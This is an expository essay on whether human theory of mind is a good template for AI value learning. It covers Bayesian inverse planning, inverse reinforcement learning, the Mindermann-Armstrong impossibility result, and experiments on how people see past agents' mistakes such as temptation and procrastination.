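# Whether human theory of mind is a good template for AI value learning

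## Inferring what people want from what they do

Theory of mind, also called mentalizing, is the human ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who sees a neighbour stop at his car, pat his pockets and walk back to the house concludes that he wants his keys and believes he left them inside. Most onlookers would reach the same conclusion within a few seconds. Value learning is the project of having a machine learn what people want or care about, instead of having programmers write it in. Some researchers propose theory of mind as a template for value learning because people already seem to learn these things about one another every day.

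The proposal is fairly precise because psychologists who study how people interpret each other use nearly the same equations as computer scientists who build value learners.

### Planning in reverse

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand, or she may simply move erratically. To choose among these explanations, an onlooker needs some idea of how goals produce movement. Inverse planning applies that idea in reverse, inferring the goals and beliefs that would lead a planning agent to act as observed.

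Many different goals fit any short stretch of behaviour, so the onlooker can only weigh them against each other. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, situation}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, situation}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{situation})$$

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the onlooker has seen the actions. The next term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the onlooker has seen any actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the onlooker multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

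The likelihood needs a theory of how people get from wanting something to doing something. Most work in this area assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often, with random slips but no systematic bias. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where *U(a)* is the utility of the option (how good it is for the person) and the sum runs over everything on offer. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. When an action is one step in a longer plan, *U* stands for the value the person can expect from that step and everything after it.

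Computer scientists call this the softmax or Boltzmann rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) gives the usual justification, that among all choice rules with the same average payoff, this one has the most entropy and so builds in the least extra information. That is a good reason for a modeller to start with this rule, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes are random.

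### A worked example

Ben chooses between a tin of tuna and a tin of anchovies, and takes the anchovies. Suppose the fish he prefers has utility 2 for him, the other has utility 0, and β is 1. If he prefers anchovies, he takes them with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If he prefers tuna, he takes the anchovies by mistake with probability 0.12. An observer who started with even odds now puts the probability that Ben prefers anchovies at 0.88.

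Most people do not prefer anchovies, though. An onlooker who knows this might start from a prior of 0.1, and then the sum is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.88}{0.1 \times 0.88 + 0.9 \times 0.12} \approx 0.45$$

So after seeing the same choice and applying the same choice rule, one onlooker is nearly sure what Ben wants, while the other is slightly inclined to think his hand slipped. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, apply these two formulas to a woman's choice of boxed lunch, and note that in real life the prior can include the knowledge that people tend to like cookies more than eggplant.

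The options Ben passed up also matter. Jern and colleagues asked people to rank 47 choices among bundles of unnamed items by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, X. Someone who takes a single sweet X and leaves a bag of four others must like X a good deal, but taking a bag of four that includes X over one other sweet reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would do that. The model's predictions agreed with the participants' rankings. In a further experiment, participants did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly, which fits a β well short of infinite.

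Ben might also have misread the labels and taken each tin for the other. If the onlooker gives that a probability of 0.2 and keeps the prior of 0.1 for anchovies, they have four explanations to weigh.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance he takes the anchovies | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers anchovies, read correctly | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Prefers anchovies, misread | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Prefers tuna, read correctly | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
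| Prefers tuna, misread | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The probability that Ben prefers anchovies falls from 0.45 to 0.23, and the most likely single explanation is that he wanted tuna and got the labels wrong. One observation has changed the onlooker's opinion of both Ben's beliefs and his tastes. The two now depend on each other, so any further evidence that he can read the labels would also be evidence that he likes anchovies.

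Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, raise the same difficulty for machine learning. If people's choices are roughly optimal, a program can learn what they value by Bayesian inverse planning. But people hold false beliefs and plan poorly, and a program that doesn't account for this will treat their errors as preferences.

More data solves only part of this problem. If Ben never misreads the labels, buying three tins of anchovies in a row raises the probability that he likes them from 0.1 to 0.98, because random slips rarely repeat. But if he might permanently confuse the two words, "prefers anchovies" and "prefers tuna but mixes up the words" always predict the same purchases. The probability that he likes anchovies then levels off at about 0.31, a figure set entirely by the priors, however long the onlooker watches. Behaviour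 also underdetermines values in a much more general way.

### The food-truck experiment

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people's judgements follow this arithmetic when beliefs and desires are both unknown. Participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. In the central scenario, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though that truck never appears on the screen.

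Sixteen people from the subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had at first believed about the far spot. The model was the Bayesian one described above, with an agent who sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, pays a small cost for every step and chooses by the softmax rule. Across 73 scenarios its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The researchers also ran cut-down rivals:

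| Model | Fit to desire ratings | Fit to belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

In a second experiment, 176 people watched an agent search for food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from his path, without seeing the carts themselves. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for predictions based on movement cues.

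This is good evidence that inverse planning describes how adults interpret a simple walk to lunch, though somewhat weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types. For desires, nearly all of the fit comes from differences between the types, and within a type the model's predictions had no detectable relation to the ratings. In the first experiment, movement cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues also left five of their original 78 scenarios out of the analysis because no rational agent would have taken those paths, and a value learner would often meet such behaviour. The student was a triangle on a screen with no real favourite truck, so the correlations can measure only how well the model agrees with human observers, not whether those observers were right.

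### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists came to the problem from engineering. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for an agent, and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and Harré trace the formulation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It assumes that the agent is optimising a reward function, and the task is to determine that function from measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if one is available.

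In 2019 the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the researchers behind the food-truck experiment, equated theory of mind with IRL. Ruiz-Serra and Harré match the reward function to desires and the agent's model of how the world works to beliefs, with the principle of rationality connecting both to action. If theory of mind and IRL are the same problem, engineers can borrow from psychology. Whatever makes IRL hard must then also make theory of mind hard, and people who manage it anyway must be using something the algorithms lack.

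The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* repeats Jara-Ettinger's comparison of a neural network with an infant. The network, trained to predict the behaviour of simulated agents, needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matches human theory of mind less closely in practice than in principle. Most IRL algorithms assume that the person they observe has a roughly correct model of the environment. In this they resemble the simplified food-truck model, whose agent always knows where the trucks are, and which could not predict people's judgements about beliefs at all. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) points out that people also explain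 each other's behaviour by habits, emotions, norms and loyalties. A standard reward function has no obvious place for these.

### What a machine could copy

"Template" can mean several things here, and a researcher may accept one of them and reject the others.

A machine could copy the structure of human inference by explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, which it would find by inverting a model of planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), for example, combines inverse planning with a language model. This structure helps most when data are scarce. In a driving task, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) compared a program that treated the other driver, a human, as approximately pursuing an unknown reward with one that trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The reward-based program learned from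 far fewer examples, but the neural network overtook it with enough data. The network's lead was large when the human driver departed far from the rationality that the reward-based program assumed.

Copying people's *prior assumptions* is a separate step. A program with the right structure that gave every taste even odds would be 88 per cent sure, after seeing Ben's purchase, that he likes anchovies. A person who knows what people usually eat would be only 45 per cent sure. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* recommends borrowing people's assumptions. Behaviour does not settle what someone wants without further assumptions, and people infer each other's wants tolerably well, so the assumptions they use seem like the place to look.

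Finally, *human judgement* could serve as the test of a correct answer. The same review argues that people should probably score programs that infer preferences, since any automatic signal good enough to do the scoring could be used for training instead. It cites a Minecraft competition in which people judge the results of tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. A neural network with no planner inside could pass this kind of test. The test also doesn't settle whose judgement counts, and an onlooker's verdict about Ben can differ from Ben's own.

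All three have to account for the difference between a model of behaviour and an observer's model, which is easy to miss because both can use the same softmax formula. A model of behaviour describes how people actually choose. An observer's model is the one people use, mostly without noticing, to interpret someone else's choices. Ho and Griffiths organise their review around a similar division between "forward models" of how people decide and "inverse models" of how people reason about the decisions of others. Suppose Ben always takes whichever tin of fish is at eye level. A good model of his behaviour would include the height of the shelf, while the observer's model most shoppers use would attribute his choice to his taste in fish. The food-truck experiment is entirely about the observer's model. Baker and colleagues fitted even its β, which was 2.5 in the first experiment, to the participants'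 ratings, so it measures how reliable people expect a walker to be, not how reliable walkers are.

The two models may agree closely where people plan well, as they probably do when walking to food, but they can differ elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are rational even in settings where they do not plan rationally. As evidence, they point out that well-known demonstrations of irrational choice still surprise people. Ho and Griffiths say outright that the assumption of human rationality is false as an account of how people decide. A machine that copied the observer's model would copy that error.

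The question is whether a machine that has to learn human values should interpret people the way people interpret each other. Supporters point out that people do this successfully from very little evidence and largely agree in their answers. They argue that a machine needs some assumptions because behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person wants, and that the assumptions people share already include a workable distinction between wishes and slips. Opponents reply that human judgement of other minds has systematic errors, varies between cultures and treats people as more rational than they are. They think a machine should use the best available model of how people actually choose, even where its conclusions would seem wrong to an ordinary observer. Much of the dispute is about whether such a model could ever separate a person's values from their mistakes without relying on human observers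 to tell them apart.

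## A proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Someone could watch Ben buy fish for the rest of his life and still not know whether he likes anchovies or permanently confuses two words. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a far more general result. If an observer assumes nothing about how well a person pursues their goals, the person's behaviour is consistent with every possible set of values. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. This is a difficulty for value learning, but it is also an argument for using human theory of mind as a template, because people routinely infer each other's values even though observation alone is not enough to do so.

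### A planner and a reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into actions. Together they produce a policy, written π, which lists what the person would do in every situation they could ever meet:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees π and has to work back to *p* and *R*.

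Nora, for example, makes herself tea at home. At the office she takes coffee, which the drinks machine lists first, although tea is the next button down. Her friends believe she prefers tea and presses the first button without thinking, and she agrees. In the model, her reward function gives tea 1 and coffee 0 in both places. Her planner picks the drink with the higher reward, except at machines, where it picks whichever is listed first.

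In the proof, the observer knows Nora's policy perfectly, including what she would do in cafés she will never visit, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching her.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Suppose someone proposes that Nora cares only about the welfare of beetles. A planner that returns "tea at home, coffee at the office" for every reward function also returns it for this one, so the proposal fits everything she does. Conversely, any planner that can produce her policy does so for some reward function.

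In the Bayesian terms of inverse planning, the observer needs the probability of the policy given the reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The last term is a prior over planners, and behaviour cannot supply it. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption.

They also measure the possible damage using regret, an approach they take from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose a machine has to bring Nora one drink. If it brings tea and she rates tea at −1 and coffee at 1, its regret is 2, the worst possible.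 If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever drink she loves, and no other rule can guarantee less.

Researchers who infer preferences from data avoid this problem by assuming a planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour then determines the reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the person's situation and doesn't affect their choices. The result assumes that the observer knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, how much the person discounts the future, and that they choose by the softmax rule. Nearly all of the ambiguity in the theorem therefore comes from not knowing the planner.

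Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that economics and IRL both assume people maximise expected reward. This assumption can work well. In the largest application they know of, route preferences inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most travellers do want to reach their destination, so the assumption cannot be far wrong there. It may be far wrong elsewhere, and Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a proof that in some settings even a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward wrong by almost any amount.

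### Four wrong explanations of the same drinks

Nobody seriously suspects Nora of living for beetles. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore build a few specific wrong pairs, which are harder to dismiss.

The first combines an *indifferent planner*, which outputs π whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything. The second uses a *greedy planner*, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward function made to measure:

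$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* the action, so Nora gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does. The third pair reverses both parts, with an *anti-greedy planner* that takes the action with the lowest reward and a reward function of −*R*<sub>π</sub>. The paper calls these three pairs degenerate.

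The same reversal works on the sensible explanation. Define the planner −*p* as one that flips the sign of any reward function and then does what *p* would do. Given −*R*, it flips the sign back, and the behaviour comes out unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

| Explanation | What Nora values | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | Tea | Takes the best drink, but presses the first button on machines | Tea in both places |
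| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Does what she does regardless of her values | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Doing exactly what she does | Takes the highest reward | Tea at home, coffee at the office |
| Anti-greedy planner | Doing anything else | Takes the lowest reward | Coffee at home, tea at the office |
| Sign-flipped pair | Coffee | Takes the worst drink, but presses the first button on machines | Coffee in both places |

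All five rows predict the same behaviour in every situation, yet their recommendations cover every possible combination of drinks. In the last row, Nora gets the coffee she wants at the office only by luck.

Asking Nora what she prefers does not help, because her answer is also behaviour, and her policy already includes saying "I prefer tea". On the sign-flipped reading, she loves coffee and wants people to know it, but she says the opposite because she fails at all her goals. An observer who believes her is assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is a good assumption but not one she can prove to anyone who doubts it.

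### Why simplicity does not help

Several no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show that no learning method succeeds on every conceivable problem. Engineers seldom worry about them, because methods that favour simple patterns do well in practice. This preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, rules out the beetles explanation, since a passion that never affects behaviour is a needless complication. The other four wrong explanations are harder to rule out.

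Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. Take any pair that fits Nora's behaviour, the sensible one included. A program for that pair needs one short extra instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, and it will produce her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent pair: output this whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero. So for every pair that fits,

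$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where *p*<sub>π</sub> is the indifferent planner and *c* is the length of the extra instructions. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need slightly different instructions, also short, and the sign-flipped pair needs two minus signs. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit, and the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

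This depends on using a programming language in which the instructions are short. Someone could contrive a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, but they would have to know that pair first.

Other measures of simplicity do no better, according to an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Counting running time need not penalise the greedy planner. It normally has to consult the policy once for every available action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can recognise this special case and consult the policy only once. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex allows mixtures, such as a model of Nora as greedy at home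 and indifferent at the office.

### The step that remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the wrong pairs are *nearly* as simple as any other, but a simplicity prior could still strongly favour the sensible pair. Such a prior typically halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program. If the sensible pair were the shortest program for Nora's behaviour, and the indifferent pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one. Ruling this out requires the sensible pair to be well above the minimum length. Mindermann and Armstrong state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally, partly because they can define "reasonable" only as compatible with human judgements about rationality.

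Their first argument is that human irrationality is intricate. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get the size of every such bias right in every situation, which makes it complicated. But any program that reproduces a person's behaviour is complicated, and the reasonable pair could be enormous and still be the shortest such program.

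A better argument is that the sensible pair contains extra information. It determines what Nora does and, for every situation, how far she falls short of what she wants. In the degenerate pairs, that shortfall is the same everywhere. Unless some simple calculation can extract the shortfalls from her behaviour, a program that contains both must be longer than one that contains only the behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation, and Mindermann and Armstrong add that thinkers have looked for a very long time. That is some evidence that none exists, but not much, because physicists also spent centuries searching for the laws of nature, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to them.

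The comparison with physics raises a larger worry, that the argument proves too much. A description of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law listing everything that ever happens would also be only slightly longer than the shortest one. But a physicist doesn't have to choose between two theories that predict the same thing in all circumstances, whereas a machine that brings Nora drinks has to choose between explanations of her behaviour that agree about everything she will ever do.

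*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) challenges the premise that human values are so complex. People want many things as means to other things, so someone who knows a few of a person's values can predict others. If so, the sensible reward function may be shorter than it looks. But simplicity would still not rule out the sign-flipped pair, which has the same structure. For example, "take the highest number", with tea at 1 and coffee at 0, is no shorter than "take the lowest number" with the two scores swapped.

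### Shared assumptions

People nevertheless routinely distinguish each other's wishes from their mistakes, and they tend to agree on which is which. Most people who heard about Nora would choose the first row of the table. The theorem applies to brains as well as computers, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they determine what counts as a value or a mistake.

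Stuart Armstrong developed the idea in blog posts, including *Humans interpreting humans* (2019), which gives some examples. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Nearly everyone accepts these statements, including the people they describe, although nobody has checked them with brain scans. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution tends to reuse mental machinery. Different people judge each other with the same machinery, and they use much of it to judge themselves.

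He turns this into a rule that a machine could adopt: one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they actually are. The theorem proves that a value learner needs some prior assumptions, which strengthens the case for copying the ones people use.

Programmers already rely on such assumptions, often without realising it. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains a neural network to detect clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not really want to see, so every label the programmers apply is a judgement about someone else's preferences. Armstrong thinks these judgements are justified, since the programmers' assumptions largely match their users'. However, he warns that these assumptions are a makeshift patchwork produced by evolution. He expects a system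 built on them to go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and he expects programmers to have to fix it by adding more assumptions.

The step from agreement to shared assumptions looks sound, because observers who began with unrelated assumptions would agree about Nora only by luck. Their agreement doesn't show that the assumptions come from evolution, though. According to the theorem, a child could not infer these assumptions from behaviour alone, but if she were born with a few, she could learn many more from the adults around her. The more of them people learn this way, the less reason there is to expect the same ones everywhere.

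### Agreement is not accuracy

People who interpret each other with the same mental machinery would agree whether or not it gave the right answers. The observed person's own agreement adds less than it seems to, because on Armstrong's account people judge themselves with much the same machinery. A reader who commented on *Humans interpreting humans* made the related point that what people take to be their goals may only be signals, and that an outburst of anger that every human recognises might be a friend's passing tantrum, a joke or a commitment to kill.

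Mindermann and Armstrong themselves point out that the agreement is also incomplete. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people within one culture disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which people commonly break a standard axiom of rational choice. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. The order of survey questions can also change the values people report holding.

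So any division of Nora's behaviour into values and mistakes also reflects the culture and personality of the person who made it, and how the question was put to them. For this reason, Mindermann and Armstrong do not think a machine can simply adopt a person's account of their own rationality.

Armstrong could reply that this variation is tiny compared with what the theorem allows. He writes that humans are essentially all the same compared with one random agent making random assumptions about another. That is probably true, and it is enough to rule out the anti-greedy planner. But most of the disputes that matter to a value learner are smaller. Nora may press the first button out of habit, or she may want more caffeine at work. Both are ordinary human explanations, and people's agreement about outlandish ones does not help a value learner choose between them.

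### Explaining the brain as well

A simple explanation of how Nora's brain works might favour one pair even if a simple explanation of her behaviour does not. A commenter called Veedrac argued for this beneath *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, starting with an example that seems to help Armstrong. A chess program looks for the move with the highest score. If someone reverses every score, has the program look for the lowest, and runs it on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the same wires light up in the same pattern. Nothing in the machine makes it a rational player rather than an anti-rational one, and Veedrac inferred that reward functions of this kind exist only in someone's model of the machine.

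But Veedrac did not accept that two equally simple models must describe equally simple physical systems. Walking downhill on a height map is no simpler than walking uphill on the inverted map, but on a real mountain, a system that goes down can be much simpler than one that climbs an imaginary inverse of the mountain. If misery differs from happiness in a similarly physical way, a creature that competently avoids misery could be simpler than one that seeks misery and keeps failing, even though the two behave identically.

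Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats an object as a rational agent to predict it. People have a powerful built-in version of this, which Armstrong calls an empathy machine. They apply it to each other instinctively, so its results feel like facts.

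Human theory of mind also predicts behaviour well, which looks like evidence that it has found something real. Armstrong explains this success by arguing that human goals, people's beliefs about their goals and their expectations of each other evolved together. Empathy therefore lets humans predict each other with little computation. A machine without that evolved capacity would need a lot, much as "Thor is angry" is a simple account of thunder only to a mind that already understands anger. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly while deciding, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

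This does not fully answer Veedrac's objection. Veedrac agreed that a reward function is an interpretation, and doubted only that all interpretations are equally simple given how a brain works. Armstrong wrote that he could not follow the point, and the two did not settle the matter.

An appendix to the paper suggests that examining an agent's decision procedure can help reveal its values. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win, in order to flatter and seduce him, and trust his confidence. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both can explain her call. Reading her decision procedure could show which one she has. It might be "estimate my chance from the cards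 and call if it is above half" if she wants money, or "estimate my chance from Bob's manner and call if it is below half" if she wants Bob to win.

But the reader has to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and brains come without labels. Access to the brain probably rules out many explanations of her behaviour, but someone still has to decide what its parts mean and which of them count as wanting. Strictly, the theorem covers only learners that see behaviour alone.

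### Evidence about values, or part of their definition

Armstrong and Veedrac give human judgement different roles. If Nora's brain or her experience settles what she wants, other people's opinions are evidence, and a machine should weigh them like testimony from a witness who is usually reliable but has known faults. If wanting is an interpretation that people place on each other, their opinions partly determine what she wants, and there is no hidden fact for them to get wrong.

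Philosophers studied this problem long before computer scientists did. David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided that he had posed the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. If facts about other people help determine what Karl wants, a machine that studies only Karl is missing some of the relevant facts.

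Some economists would object to both views. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise colleagues who treat every departure from rational choice as a mistake and try to reconstruct the preferences behind it. The planner-reward model also assumes that such preferences exist, but perhaps Nora has no settled view about office coffee to discover.

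The view that human assumptions simply define a person's values is hard to accept, because everyone can be wrong about what someone values. Suppose all Nora's friends think she takes coffee from the office machine only out of habit, because she always presses the first button. Then an engineer swaps the buttons so that tea comes first. If she still takes coffee, her friends will admit they misjudged her. But no behaviour would persuade them that she is trying as hard as she can to be miserable and failing. Human assumptions seem to work as a definition when they rule out extreme interpretations like this one, and as fallible evidence otherwise.

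A machine might then need much less from people than a full copy of their theory of mind. Mindermann and Armstrong hope to make only minimal normative assumptions and learn the rest from data. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), an economics paper that predates the theorem, argues that choices alone never reveal well-being, even if people are fully rational. Someone who always picks cake over a painful death might, for all her choices show, be happiest when death is the only option. But the paper also shows how much we can infer from choices once we add one modest assumption.

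In their example, a woman bets on coin tosses. After three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With a fair coin, this costs her $2.50 on average. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and with no previous tosses she makes neither. An observer who assumes that the tosses don't change how much she values money can infer that she believes the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

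The observer can now use the mistake to learn her tastes. After three more heads, she chooses a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she prefers oranges. The observer has learned both a bias and a preference from behaviour and one assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational woman who simply enjoys betting on tails after heads would act in the same way. Common sense rules out this explanation, and it again comes from people, though here it amounts to a single proposition that hardly anyone would dispute.

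Schwarzer and colleagues accept the theorem and replace assumptions about the planner with examples. They train a network on behaviour paired with the reward functions behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data the network's inferences approach the best possible, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. The method also requires somebody to know the rewards in the training examples. An experimenter can tell volunteers what to aim for and assume that they do so, but for values that nobody assigned, a person still has to supply the labels.

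## Two experiments in which people see past an agent's mistakes

Baker and colleagues dropped five scenarios from the food-truck study because no rational agent would have walked those paths. Two other experiments showed participants roughly that kind of behaviour. Each includes a case in which an agent goes to one place twice and another once, but there is good reason to think it prefers the place it chose once. An observer who only counts visits gets the preference backwards. Many participants did not simply count, so these experiments are some of the better evidence that a value learner could learn something from human judgement.

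### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that treats all mistakes as random slips could predict very well whether this person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

Their experiment uses a milder temptation. A map shows a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into one of the donut branches on the way. She should have gone to the other branch if she wanted donuts, because it was closer to her starting point, and kept walking if she wanted the café.

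Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. It is a model of impatience in which a reward of utility *U*, delayed by *d* steps, is worth

$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

to the person now, where *k* sets how impatient they are. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 today. But 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44) beats 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the 100. Exponential discounting, which cuts the value by the same fraction every day, never produces this reversal.

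Suppose a donut is worth 5 to Alice and a meal at the café 12, again with *k* = 1. The first donut branch is three steps away, the second is four, and the café is six. At the start, the nearest donut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the café is worth 12/7 = 1.71, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the donut is worth its full 5 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 4, so she goes in for the donut.

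Alice is a *naive* planner because she did not foresee that she would change her mind. Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is a *sophisticated* planner who predicts her own choices correctly. She knows the short route would end in a donut, so she takes a longer one that avoids the second branch. If that route is eight steps long, the café is worth 12/9, or 1.33, which is more than the 1.25 she would get from going straight to the first branch.

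The difference between them is a small change to one equation. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, seen from a distance of *d* steps, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where *s′* is the next situation, *a′* is what the planner expects to do there, and 𝔼 is an average over the possibilities. A naive planner predicts *a′* as if she would still be looking at her options from a distance of *d* + 1. A sophisticated planner predicts it with the delay reset to zero, which is how things will look to her when she gets there. Both choose by the softmax rule.

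An observer who sees only the path has to work out all of this at once. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's beliefs about which shops are open, the utility she gets from each, whether she discounts and whether she does so naively, her discount rate *k*, and the amount of noise in her choices.

Given Alice's path, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café better than donuts, or she would have gone to the first branch, but not much better, or she would have walked past the second. With the distances and the *k* above, the café must be worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as a donut.

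If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have wanted noodles, believed the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found out it wasn't. The program weighs this explanation of her path against temptation and noise.

Evans and colleagues apply the same method to procrastination in the slides for a talk. Suppose you promise to comment on a friend's paper, but a week later you still haven't. An observer who assumes you are rational concludes that you hardly care about helping. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting also lowers their estimate of how much you care, but by less, because impatience explains some of the delay.

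### What people made of the paths

In the first of three studies, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had watched two earlier episodes that suggested the agent preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, ahead of wanting variety, liking a long walk or simply preferring donuts.

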